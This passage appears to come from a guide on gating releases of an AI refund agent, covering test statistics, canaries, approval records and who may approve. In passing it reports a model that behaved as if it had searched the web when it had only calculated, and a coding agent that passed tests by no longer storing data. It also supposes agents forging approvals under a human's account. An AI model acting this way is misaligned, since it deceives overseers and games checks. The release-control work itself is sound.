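lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [ w + √(8 ln(1/c) / m) ]
```

Here *d* is the average gain that the usual grader found on *n* test cases, and *w* is the average amount by which it exaggerated that gain on *m* calibration cases. The square roots allow for unlucky samples. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded scores is likely to stray from its true value. The letters *e* and *c* stand for the chance of error that the team accepts in each sample:

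```
e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)
```

Here, α is the upper limit on the total chance of ever accepting a candidate that fails the requirements, *R* is the number of tests, and *j* is the candidate's place in the sequence. Later candidates get a smaller share of α, so a team cannot get a bad change through just by submitting many candidates.

Two further formulas give sample sizes that are large enough for a good candidate to pass with high probability:

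```
n ≥ 8 ln(1/e) / (λ² g²)          m ≥ 32 ln(1/c) / ((1 − λ)² g²)
```

The margin *g* is the distance between the true gain and the pass mark, and λ divides that margin between the two samples. For the first candidate, with two tests, α = 0.05, *g* = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, *e* is 0.15 / (9.87 × 2), or about 0.0076, and ln(1/*e*) is 4.88. For each test, the company needs about 3,900 test cases (8 × 4.88 / 0.01) and about 15,600 calibration cases (32 × 4.88 / 0.01).

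With samples of that size, both square roots are 0.05. Suppose the main measure is the share of claims settled correctly without an employee, and the pass mark is a gain of 0.05. The grader's scores show a gain of 0.30, and calibration shows that this is 0.05 too high. The lower bound is 0.30 − 0.05 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.15, so release 15 passes. If the scores instead showed a gain of 0.20 that was 0.15 too high, perhaps because the grader scored longer and politer replies more generously, the bound would be −0.05 and the release would fail.

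The sample sizes are a serious obstacle. Calibration requires people to judge both versions' answers, which would take about 1,040 hours for 15,600 cases at two minutes an answer. A margin of 0.2 is also unrealistically large for a protected measure. If the company tolerates a two-point loss in accuracy and release 15 is exactly as accurate as before, *g* is 0.02 and both samples must be a hundred times larger. These are worst-case formulas, and Lonkar mentions tighter methods for scores that vary little. Few companies could follow the formulas as written, but they show how little a few hundred test cases can prove about a small loss.

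Lonkar tested the procedure only in simulation, with no real agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, and each candidate was equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. When the grader exaggerated by 0.25, a harmful candidate looked like a gain of 0.15. The gate then accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns without the correction and in none with it. By chance, about three campaigns would contain no harmful candidate at all.

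These results depend heavily on the simulated numbers. When the grader exaggerated by 0.10 or not at all, the uncorrected gate accepted no harmful candidates either. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates, though it accepted all of them with 20,000. The correction failed when the calibration cases were unrepresentative. In a run where the grader exaggerated by 0.05 on those cases but by 0.25 on the test cases, the corrected gate accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. The refund company would risk the same failure if it calibrated its grader on simple claims for broken items and then relied on it for bundles.

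### Shadow runs and replayed traffic

If release 15's results differ from the employees' on 3% of the 20,000 daily requests in the shadow run, employees will have to recheck 600 cases a day, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. In some of those cases, the employees will have made the mistake.

The comparison becomes unreliable once the agent acts differently from the employee. If release 15 refuses a claim that an employee paid, the customer still thanks the company for the money in the next message, and the company never finds out how the customer would have responded to a refusal. The gateway also has to return some result when it blocks a payment. If it always reports success, nobody learns what release 15 does when the payment service is down.

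*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a replay of past work also leaves out jobs rejected before they reached the queue and any effect a live system may have on which jobs arrive later. For example, quick refunds could lead shoppers to claim more often.

Williams and colleagues measured how well replayed traffic predicts real behaviour. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those after release. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay's predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

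The replay's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the replay software and the live system, not from changes in what users wrote. The refund company should therefore run its shadow copy through the same router, settings and tool software as the live agent.

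Tools that change outside systems are hard to test safely. The OpenAI researchers explain that rebuilding the exact state of every such system is often impractical, but letting an unreleased model act on the live systems can cause real harm during the test. In coding tasks, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only services, a second model that tried to pick the real run from a pair was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked those sources, the second model was wrong only 11.6% of the time. The result is encouraging for code repositories, but it doesn't show that a model can imitate a shop's customers or its bank.

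Nubank simulates the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four released versions of its card-delivery agent. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers wrote far too much, staying within 50 words in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. The simulation still caught faults before they reached customers, including a model installed without the software that reads its tool calls. But it used imitations of the tools that change records, so the real tools' side effects remained untested.

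### Rare failures in a canary

A canary tests the release on real payments and real customers, which the earlier steps leave out, but its small size makes rare faults easy to miss. Suppose release 15 makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests, such as sending a refund to someone else's card. A random 5% of the company's traffic is 1,000 requests a day. The chance of at least one such mistake in *n* requests is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 50% for a week of 7,000 requests, so a release with this fault has about an even chance of getting through the week without one. The canary needs about 30,000 requests, or 30 days, for a 95% chance that the mistake occurs at least once. After the full release to 16,500 requests a day, the same mistake would happen about 12 times a week.

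Under the rule of three, if *n* requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 is used because a fault with that rate would stay hidden in only about 5% of such samples. A week of 7,000 requests with no failures therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 in 2,300, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 could still be present. Lonkar's simulation had no harmful acceptances in 3,000 campaigns, which puts the upper limit on their rate at about 1 in 1,000.

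In both calculations, *n* has to be the number of requests in which somebody would have noticed the failure. If employees check 100 of the 1,000 daily requests, and only they can spot the mistake, the wait grows from 30 days to 300. Requests from only a few shops also provide less evidence, because they resemble one another. It makes more sense to provoke very rare and serious faults in regression tests, and to cap their damage at the gateway, than to wait for them to appear in a canary.

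Traffic may also change during the canary. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that when a team updates a model because the data has changed, that change can distort both the new version and the test. If the company makes release 15 more generous about late parcels during a courier strike, a canary in the same week will make release 15 look good. Comparing it with release 14 on the same days doesn't help, because both versions are handling strike claims.

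### Looking at the results every day

People will look at a canary's results every morning, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Suppose two releases are equally good, and the company tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the company tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, the chance rises to about 19%. A team that is keen to release will tend to stop when the results favor the new version.

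Sequential methods control the overall chance of error when a team checks results repeatedly. Some allow any number of checks, while others require the team to fix the number beforehand. The crudest method is to plan ten checks and test at the 0.5% level each time. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites frameworks for ordinary software that use sequential testing to widen a release in steps. Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the results clearly favour one of two explanations. In his experiments, it cut the number of test runs by 78%.

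For the refund tool, the two explanations could be that 0.5% of payments are wrong, which the company would accept, or that 2% are, which it would not. The test's running score starts at zero. Each wrong payment adds 1.386, the natural logarithm of 2% divided by 0.5%. Each correct payment subtracts 0.0152, the natural logarithm of 99.5% divided by 98%. If the company allows a 5% chance of failing an acceptable release and a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one, release 15 fails if the score reaches +2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94.

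Release 15 passes after 194 correct payments in a row and fails if three of the first 82 are wrong. Each mistake takes about 91 correct payments to offset. Employees can update the score after every payment without invalidating the test. The test assumes that payments are independent. A bad policy file could break that assumption by causing a run of identical mistakes, but the company will want to stop the release then anyway.

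### Canaries at a company with 100 million users

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank releases its support agents. New versions start with 1% to 5% of traffic while the team watches four measures: the self-service rate (the share of cases that need no human), customer satisfaction, transfers to people, and errors. The satisfaction score, taken from a survey after the conversation, is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, so it runs from −100 to 100.

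For the card-delivery agent, the bank built ten variants, used automatic graders to drop the unpromising ones, and started each live variant at 1% of traffic. The table shows the live results for all five agents in the study, in percentage points.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
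| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

These are large gains, but the paper gives no sample sizes, margins of error, or limits at which the team would have stopped a variant. The card-delivery comparison had a weak baseline, because the old agent could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff. Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise satisfaction at the expense of self-service by transferring every difficult customer to a person, so neither number means much without the other.

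In the same study, four of Nubank's automatic graders matched the majority of its human experts on 73% to 89% of cases after automatic tuning. Before tuning, one of them did worse than always giving the most common answer. Errors this large are a good reason to take the calibration step seriously, even for a team that can't match Lonkar's sample sizes.

The later Nubank study does give margins of error. When the bank replaced the model behind its card-management agent, self-service rose by 8.8 points (95% interval 8.0 to 9.7) and satisfaction fell by 1.2 points (interval for the change −4.0 to +1.6). The data are compatible with a loss of almost four points in satisfaction, so Alcobaça and colleagues go too far in concluding that the new model matched the old one on that measure. The model would have passed if the bank had decided beforehand to tolerate a five-point loss, but the result would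 have been inconclusive with a three-point margin.

### Stop limits for the refund tool

A usable limit for stopping a canary names the event, the source of the data, the period or number of cases, and what happens when the limit is exceeded. "Stop if more than 2% of payments are wrong" works badly because it leaves out the period or number of cases. If one of the first ten payments is wrong, the rate is 10% and the canary stops, probably unnecessarily. After 5,000 payments, the same rule permits 100 wrong ones. The company also has to write the limit down before the canary starts, when nobody is yet tempted to explain away a bad result.

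For stage 2, in which three pilot shops send 200 requests a day and employees check all of them, the limits could look like this:

| What the company counts | Source | Limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payments for an order, payments to the wrong person, or another customer's data in a reply | Payment records and employee checks | One case | Payments stop |
| Wrong payments | Employee checks | Running score reaches +2.94 | Payments stop |
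| Justified claims refused | Employee checks | A separate running score reaches +2.94 | Payments stop |
| Money lost through wrong payments | Employee checks | $500 in any seven days | Payments stop |
| Payment attempts that the gateway refuses | Gateway log | Ten in one hour | Payments stop |
| Requests that nobody has checked | Employee checks | Any older than one working day | Payments stop until the checks catch up |

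The first limit needs no statistics, because the company would not accept even one such case in a trial of this size. The third guards against an agent that avoids wrong payments only by refusing everyone. The fifth follows *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which lists unusual patterns of tool calls and alerts about leaked data among the triggers for a rollback. The last prevents a canary from looking healthy just because the employees are too busy to find its mistakes.

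Staying within these limits is not enough to justify a wider release, since a canary that handled only 20 claims would probably stay within them too. Before stage 3, the company could require both running scores to reach −2.94, at least 14 days of operation, and 100 checked bundle claims without an error. By the rule of three, those 100 claims would put the error rate for bundles below about 3%. If bundles make up 5% of claims at the pilot shops, the shops get ten a day and the check takes ten days. If bundles make up less, stage 2 has to last longer or employees have to keep handling them.

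In stage 3 the company can add a comparison with similar shops on release 14, for example of the share of customers who write again within seven days. If that share is normally 10%, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 4,200 requests in each group, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise. The randomly chosen shops send about 700 requests a day, so collecting enough takes six days, plus a week to see whether the last customers write again. It will take longer if the shops differ a lot from one another. The company should set the dates for this comparison in advance and use the limits in the table for daily decisions.

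## What exactly does an approval authorise?

Before release 15 pays its first refund, someone with the authority to approve it must do so. In many companies, that approval is a chat message. An engineer posts the test results, the head of payments answers "looks good", and the engineer starts the release. Both may know exactly what she meant, but software can't work it out from those two words, and a few months later they may disagree about it themselves.

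An approval record stores the decision in fields that software can compare with a request. For the first stage of the refund plan, in which one shop gets payments on cheap orders, it might look like this:

| Field | Approval 208 | What "looks good" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Head of payments, from her own account | Whether this person may approve payments |
| Action | Start a canary | Whether to pay real refunds or only run in shadow |
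| Target | Live refund service, shop-0047 | One shop or all of them |
| Exact version | refund-agent 15, with the hash of its manifest | Whether a later prompt edit counts |
| Scope | Orders worth up to $20, payments up to $300 a day | How much money is at risk |
| Issued | 5 October 2026, 09:40 UTC | Which test results existed at the time |
| Expiry | 12 October 2026, 17:00 UTC | Whether the answer still holds in December |
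| Used | No | Whether it covers a second attempt |

Most of these fields come from *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an account of how one company releases code that AI agents write. It treats an approval as a receipt that works once, and gives a rule for when the receipt is valid:

```
valid(r, G)  ⇔  trusted(r.actor)
             ∧  r.target = target(G)
             ∧  r.version = H(G)
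             ∧  allowed(r.action, r.scope)
             ∧  ¬ r.consumed
             ∧  fresh(r, G)
```

Here *r* is the approval, *G* is the current state of the work, and *H(G)* is the exact version up for release. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An approval is valid only if the approver is on the list of people who may give it, it names this target and this version, the requested action falls within its scope, nobody has used it yet, and it is still fresh. An approval is fresh if it has not expired and nothing else has happened that the company has decided should cancel it.

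The formula has a small error: it compares the approval's action with the approval's own scope, while the explanation beside it refers to the requested action. The explanation must be right, because a program that followed the formula literally would never check the request.

With that correction, the release service would treat requests under approval 208 as follows:

| Request | Result | Condition that fails |
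|---|---|---|
| Start release 15 at shop-0047 within the approved limits | Allowed | None |
| Add a second shop | Refused | Target |
| Raise the daily limit to $500 | Refused | Scope |
| Start it with one word of the prompt changed | Refused | Version |
| Start it again after a return to shadow | Refused | Already used |
| Start it on 13 October | Refused | Freshness |
| Start it on the word of a programmer who isn't on the list | Refused | Approver |

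Reducing the daily limit to $200 needs no new approval because it stays inside the scope. Extending the same release to the second shop does need one. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry standard for protecting software against tampering, similarly limits a code approval to one context, so moving reviewed content to another context requires a new review.

The release service marks approval 208 as used when it writes the shop's release record. If the first payment used up the approval instead, the canary could make only one payment. Before each payment, the gateway also checks that the approval still matches and has not expired or been revoked.

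### The rule in use at one company

MewDesign sells an AI design product. Its coding agents plan, write and review changes to that product, then release them to a test environment. The study concerns the release of code written by agents rather than changes to the agents themselves, but the approval problem is much the same. The agents coordinate through GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss proposed changes, called pull requests. Each saved version of the code is called a commit and is identified by a hash. People approve each plan and each commit that goes to the test environment, and only people can release to customers.

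Pang and colleagues audited the records that this system created over about 55 hours in July 2026. They found 50 records across 26 work items: 14 plans, 17 notes on a task's phase or which agent held it, seven reviews, five test locks and seven reports of test evidence. A test lock fixes the exact commit that may go to the test environment. Of the five pull requests with a lock, three reached that environment, and the company checked the running system to confirm that the right version was live. The other two stopped before their code was added to the test version. The tasks were too few and too different to give a success rate, and Pang and colleagues don't present the result as one.

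In one of the three releases, an agent posted a plan at 05:17. At 05:59 somebody replied with the approval phrase and some extra text, and the software did not accept it. The exact phrase arrived at 08:03, so the rule delayed approval by about two hours. The software requires an exact match because a reply such as "approved, except for the login page" also contains the word "approved". At 13:52 a person approved one exact commit for testing, and by 14:16 the agents had verified the test version.

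At 14:59, a further review led to a new commit. The test lock, approval and test evidence belonged to the previous commit, so all three lapsed. At 15:56, the reviewing agent looked at the new commit and stopped the release because the automatic checks, though green, still referred to an earlier state of the code. Nobody had to judge whether the new commit was close enough to the old one, a judgement people in a hurry tend to get wrong.

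This is one episode at one company. All the authors work there, and the person who designed most of the system also carried out the audit. Some of the controls are only procedural. Software checks the approver and the version, but the code can still change between the check and when the agent records the result. Other prohibitions exist only as written instructions to the agents, and such instructions often failed in the tests of prompt rules described earlier.

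The agents also post under a human's GitHub account, so the account name doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote a comment. If that person is also an approver, an agent could in principle write an approval that passes the check. The audit did not test for this. The refund company should give its agents separate accounts without approval rights.

### Checking again when the action happens

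An approval can match every field and still be wrong a few days later, because the facts behind it have changed. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior employee. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, so the approval, though correct when given, no longer justifies the payment.

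Their solution separates the approval, which is a past decision, from an "allowance", which is permission to act now. The controller stores every fact and rule the decision relied on. If any of them changes, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again. The program that makes the payment must confirm the allowance immediately beforehand, and no relevant change may occur between the check and the payment. The old allowance stays void even if the estimate later returns to $4,800.

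The authors tested this on 42 cases that they wrote themselves. In 15 of them, a change after an approval made it invalid. A comparison system that did not recheck approvals necessarily missed all 15. The new system held back 14 of the actions and had to correct one that had already gone out when the facts changed. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to people for a decision, while the comparison system sent 5. The authors acknowledge that a simpler system that applied the current rules just before each payment would catch many of the same changes. Two of the four authors use email addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in "runtime control", and the paper doesn't declare one. The argument for rechecking approvals is sound without the experiment, which adds little to it.

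An expiry date is a cruder protection. *Approved Too Late* (2026) simulated five systems that adjust themselves while they run, and found that after the same delay, the right verdict on a proposed action had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. A single expiry period would therefore be much too long for some systems and needlessly short for others. The paper also recommends deciding in advance what happens when an approval lapses. The refund company has already done this in its release record, which returns the shop to release 14.

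The final check has to include every fact the decision depends on. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the refund policy changed just after the software had checked it. The system that made the refund went ahead in all 100 repetitions when it verified only that the order was unchanged, and refused in all 100 when it also verified the policy version. At the refund company, the gateway should check the limits and commit to the payment in one locked step. If it can't, an employee who lowers a limit has to accept that a payment already on its way may exceed the new limit.

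Ordinary software has long had a small version of this check. GitLab's *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* records a customer's request for one in which a program asking to merge a change names the commit it expects, and the server refuses if the code has changed since that commit.

When an approval concerns a single action, such as a refund above the agent's limit, the software must also preserve what the employee approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call, including the tool and the amounts, and continues from that copy after approval, so the agent can't get approval for $60 and then refund $80. But the copy won't show whether a colleague has refunded the same order in the meantime, so the gateway still needs the fresh check.

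### An approval that the software never read

*The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (Gavrilov and Ylli, 2026) describes a release process that has approvals but no way to enforce them. The system is a web application without an AI agent. The team builds each release once, as a single file, and uploads that file to a test environment and then to production. The team released 22 versions this way between 27 July and 24 August 2026.

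The team decided on each release together and recorded the decision in its development forum. The release software did not check the forum and installed any file placed in the production folder, so anyone who could write to that folder could release anything. The team stored a hash of each file, but no step compared the uploaded file with it or checked that the file going to production was the one that had run in the test environment. The release software also did not record who uploaded the file.

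Gavrilov and Ylli, who built and ran this system, openly describe the checks it lacked. They don't report that anyone released a wrong file, but if someone had uploaded the wrong build under the right name, the forum would have shown an approval and the software would have installed the file. They say each missing check could be added in one step. In this case, the team would store the file's hash in the approval, and the release software would refuse a file that didn't match.

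The release also depended on a background program that the approved file didn't cover. This program ran on a separate server and kept running the previous version, without giving an error, until somebody restarted it. The team changed its release command on 19 August to include it. This is a reason to tie the refund agent's approval to the hash of the whole manifest. If the approval named only the model and the prompt, someone could replace the order lookup without a new approval.

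### Who may approve

The person who wrote a change is badly placed to notice its flaws and may occasionally want to hide something. SLSA's highest level therefore requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. They must agree to the final version, so if the author makes another edit during the review, someone has to review that edit too.

A reviewer can accidentally bypass the requirement for a second person's approval. Suppose one employee writes a new refund prompt, and a second corrects a sentence in it and then approves the result. Nobody else has checked the correction. GitHub has an option that prevents this by requiring approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who made it. Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) describes how the company's merging tool now follows this option.

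With agents it is less obvious who the author is. An employee who asks an agent to rewrite the prompt and then approves the result may feel like an independent reviewer, but the change was that employee's idea. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* deals with this in a simple way. Where a repository requires approvals, a user's approval of their own Copilot pull request doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it. (Copilot is GitHub's coding agent.)

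Since September 2026, Copilot can also be the approver. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let its approval count towards the required number of approvals and can restrict it to certain files. The feature is off by default, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval as it does a person's. Whether the approver must be human is a separate question from whether the approver is independent of the author. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewing agent with the same premises and context as the author may just repeat the author's conclusion. Under SLSA, only humans count as trusted people, although an organisation can exempt specific, well-protected robots.

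Job titles alone don't separate the roles. Gavrilov and Ylli's team had developers, a release engineer and a systems operator, but the release engineer also had access to the environments, so the software did not enforce the division. The refund company's release service can enforce it by refusing approval from any account that has edited part of the manifest since release 14, and from anyone who instructed an agent to make such an edit. In a very small company this may leave no eligible approver who understands the change, in which case an outside reviewer is better than a colleague who clicks "approve" without reading.

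### What the approver should see

Bhadane and colleagues give an example of an approval based on a bad summary. An insurance company is considering cover for a property worth $8.2 million, and software finds three separate exceptions to the company's guidelines. An agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends going ahead, and a junior underwriter approves based on that summary. The underwriter lacks the authority to approve such a large risk, but the summary would have misled even a senior colleague.

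The example is invented, but an agent could similarly summarise the test report for release 15 as "accuracy up, minor regressions" when one of the regressions is a second payment for the same order. The approver should see the facts first, with any summary clearly labelled as a summary.

SLSA requires a readable comparison of the old and new versions. For the refund agent, the page could show:

- the changed lines in the manifest and the prompt, with the names of the people who changed them
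- the new permission, which is pay-refund
- every test case that release 14 passed and release 15 failed
- the shop, the limits, the expiry date and the most that release 15 could pay out in total

Approval 208 allows $300 a day on up to eight calendar dates, so it can cost at most $2,400. The changed lines alone would not be enough, as the prompt edit to the product-review agent showed.

The page should also show exactly what the software will enforce. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that creates the approver's view and the later check from the same stored content. It then compares the approved changes with the changes that occurred. In the paper's example, someone approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch detects the extra entry before the change becomes final and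 reverses both. In tests on 12 business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and fault and let all the fault-free runs through. The researchers chose the faults, and the method works best where the software can hold a change back for inspection, which is rarely possible with a bank payment.

EffectMatch also marks an approval as used before the action begins. If the program crashes halfway, the approval stays used and someone has to request another. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a restarted program from making the same payment twice.

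### Emergency changes

Most emergencies at the refund company need no approval, because monitoring software and employees can always lower a limit or withdraw a release. Approval becomes a problem when the repair is a new version. Suppose the owner of the order database renames a field at two in the morning, and both releases start misreading orders. An employee can stop the payments at once, but the drafts are wrong too. The engineer on call writes a fix, which becomes release 16, and nobody else is awake to approve it.

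The company could let the engineer issue a narrower emergency approval for their own fix. It would apply only to the exact manifest of release 16, allow drafts but no payments, and expire at noon. Release 16 would still pass through the shadow and canary stages, in minutes instead of days. In the morning a second person would review it and issue a normal approval. If nobody did, release 16 would stop at noon and employees would answer the requests themselves until someone dealt with the release. The fix could run for ten hours without a second person's approval, but the exact version, the limits and the log would remain in place.

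Switching off the approval check for an hour in an emergency means any other change can get through as well, and people forget to switch it back on. Under SLSA, the gap also breaks the control's continuity, so the company could claim that every change had a review only from the first version after it restored the check. Bhadane and colleagues allow special access for emergencies (often called "break-glass" access) but require a log of it.

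### The audit trail

Suppose a customer asks in December why the agent refunded only $12 in October. An employee should be able to trace the payment to the gateway's log entry, then to the revision of the release record, and then to the approval. The approval should include a hash of the page that the approver saw. Bhadane and colleagues store such a hash, which makes it harder to claim later that the page showed something else.

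SLSA calls for the system to create such records at the time of the change, because a history reconstructed afterwards is less credible. It also recommends that removing anything from the history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. The refund company should also log refusals, including the condition that failed. A run of refused requests may mean that someone is testing the limits, or just that the approval form is confusing.

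A team also has to keep its logs long enough to answer later questions about a release. Gavrilov and Ylli's system kept its application logs for 180 days but some of its installation logs for only 14, so some records of an October release would have been gone by December. Their system wasn't subject to an audit, but they summarise what auditors look for elsewhere. The handbook used by US banking regulators calls for a request, approvals, test evidence, a plan for reversing the change and a review afterwards. Storing these with each approval saves the team from having to collect them later from old chat messages.

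### When approvals lapse too often

Strict approval rules can cancel approvals of changes that nobody has touched. GitHub has a setting that cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because otherwise an attacker could add dangerous code just before a merge. But Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes a team that approves several pull requests and merges the first, after which GitHub cancels the approvals of all the others because the merge changed the shared code they start from.

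In the GitHub discussion *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, one user reports turning the protection off to get past the error. This is only one anecdote, but it is plausible. A rule that cancels so many approvals that people turn it off can protect less than a looser rule they would leave on.

One remedy is to cancel an approval only if the proposed edit has changed. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) says that approvals stay valid in most cases where the shared code changes but nothing new enters the pull request. Graphite's add-on *dismiss-stale-approvals* compares the old and new edits and cancels the approval only if they differ. This works less well for agents because the same prompt edit can have a different effect on a new model, so an unchanged edit is not enough to keep the approval valid.

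Lyu and colleagues propose a finer method, in which the software stores the conditions that justify an action and checks only those affected by a change. In their example, an agent has proposed an £80 refund for a defective product and is waiting for approval. The refund limit is £100.

| Change while the refund waits | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
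| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| The record now shows no defect | Sends the case back to the agent |
| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker pays the refund | Blocks the refund |

In 210,000 runs, the method gave the intended result every time. A simpler system that restarted after any change blocked every invalid action, but also discarded all 84,000 that were still justified. The 210,000 runs repeat only 15 different cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the result mainly shows that the program works as designed. Listing the conditions is harder. When the researchers randomly removed the link to the one critical condition in 5% of the unsafe runs, about 5% of the invalid actions went through. Any condition that the team forgets to list can let invalid actions through in the same way.

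The refund company can use the same idea for shop policies by recording a separate policy version for each shop, so that an edit cancels only that shop's approval. The manifest for release 15 instead fixes the policy texts of all 400 shops under one date, so any edit would cancel every shop's approval. If each shop edits its policy twice a year, that would happen about twice a day. The rule for memory has to be looser still, because the manifest fixes only the format of the notes. The approval can cover that format and the rules for writing the notes, but not the notes themselves.

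For prompts I would not expect such a shortcut to work, because nobody can list in advance which words matter.

The company can instead make the new approval easier. Rerunning its 1,000 regression cases five times would cost about $150 at three cents a run, and the approver would then see one changed line, the cases whose results changed and the limits from the previous approval. Employees can also collect small edits and submit them once a week, so that a corrected comma doesn't need its own approval.

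## When must a person approve a change, and when can software decide?

The head of payments needs to review a change that gives the refund agent a new power to pay refunds, but hardly needs to review a corrected comma. Most changes to the agent fall somewhere between the two. So far, an employee with a valid approval has had to request every promotion. Under automatic promotion, software moves a candidate to its next stage once the results meet limits set beforehand. People still choose those limits and the changes they apply to, so the company is choosing between approving each change and approving a class of changes in advance.

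### What a person can add

Tests check an agent against what somebody wrote down, and people often leave out what seems obvious. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program calculated each answer on request. The written requirements did not include keeping the data that users entered. Automatic promotion would have released this program, but a programmer who read the code would probably have noticed the problem.

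The refund company could have similar trouble with one of its measures, the share of customers who write again within seven days. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent end each refusal with "this decision is final". Fewer customers write back, so the measure improves. An employee who read twenty of these replies would see that the agent was discouraging people from disputing refusals, some of which were wrong.

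Other decisions are matters of policy that no test can settle, such as whether a shop should accept returns after 45 days instead of 30. Song keeps such decisions in a "behaviour contract", a written statement of what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back for lack of evidence. The business owner approves the intended behaviour, and the contract gets a new version only when that behaviour changes, not when someone rewrites a prompt with the same aim. The refund company could let software check whether a candidate still meets the contract but require a person to approve any change to the contract. This division isn't perfect, because a prompt rewrite can also change what the agent does in cases the contract doesn't cover.

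Approval also makes somebody responsible. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, 38% said their organisation had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Naming an approver settles who is responsible for a release, provided that person could have refused it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends assigning responsibility only to people who have control. The OpenAI staff who had doubts about the GPT-4o update lacked that control because they could not block its launch.

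### What approval costs

Waiting for approval can harm customers too. If a corrected order lookup is ready on Friday evening and the approver returns on Monday, customers get wrong answers all weekend. People also bundle changes to avoid repeated waits. The weekly batch of small prompt edits suggested earlier needs fewer approvals, but if the batch causes a problem, the company has to work out which of the ten edits caused it.

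The best-known evidence on approval comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a change advisory board, released less often, took longer to get a change to users and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and again found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

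This is a serious argument against sending every change to a committee, but it has limits. The data are correlations between survey answers, and fragile systems may lead a company both to set up a committee and to release slowly. The finding also concerns approval from outside the team, and the researchers favoured review by colleagues within it. The data come from ordinary software, before companies had agents that could pay the wrong customer without causing an error message.

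DORA's newer reports include two findings related to approval, though neither shows who should approve a change to an agent. In the 2023 report, teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. In the 2025 report, greater use of AI in development was associated with more frequent but less stable releases.

Approvers can also stop reading carefully. If the head of payments gets 20 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, she needs more than three hours. She will probably start to skim, especially if the last hundred were fine.

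The company could not tell this from her approval rate. If 2% of changes are bad, a reviewer who catches every bad one approves 98%, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Over 50 changes, the difference is a single refusal. The company should also look at how often reviewers edit a change before approving it and how often it later rolls the change back. Suppose one reviewer approves 49 of 50 changes after editing 12, and the company later rolls back one. Another approves all 50 without an edit, and the company rolls back four. The second reviewer is probably not reading closely, although they may have received harder changes.

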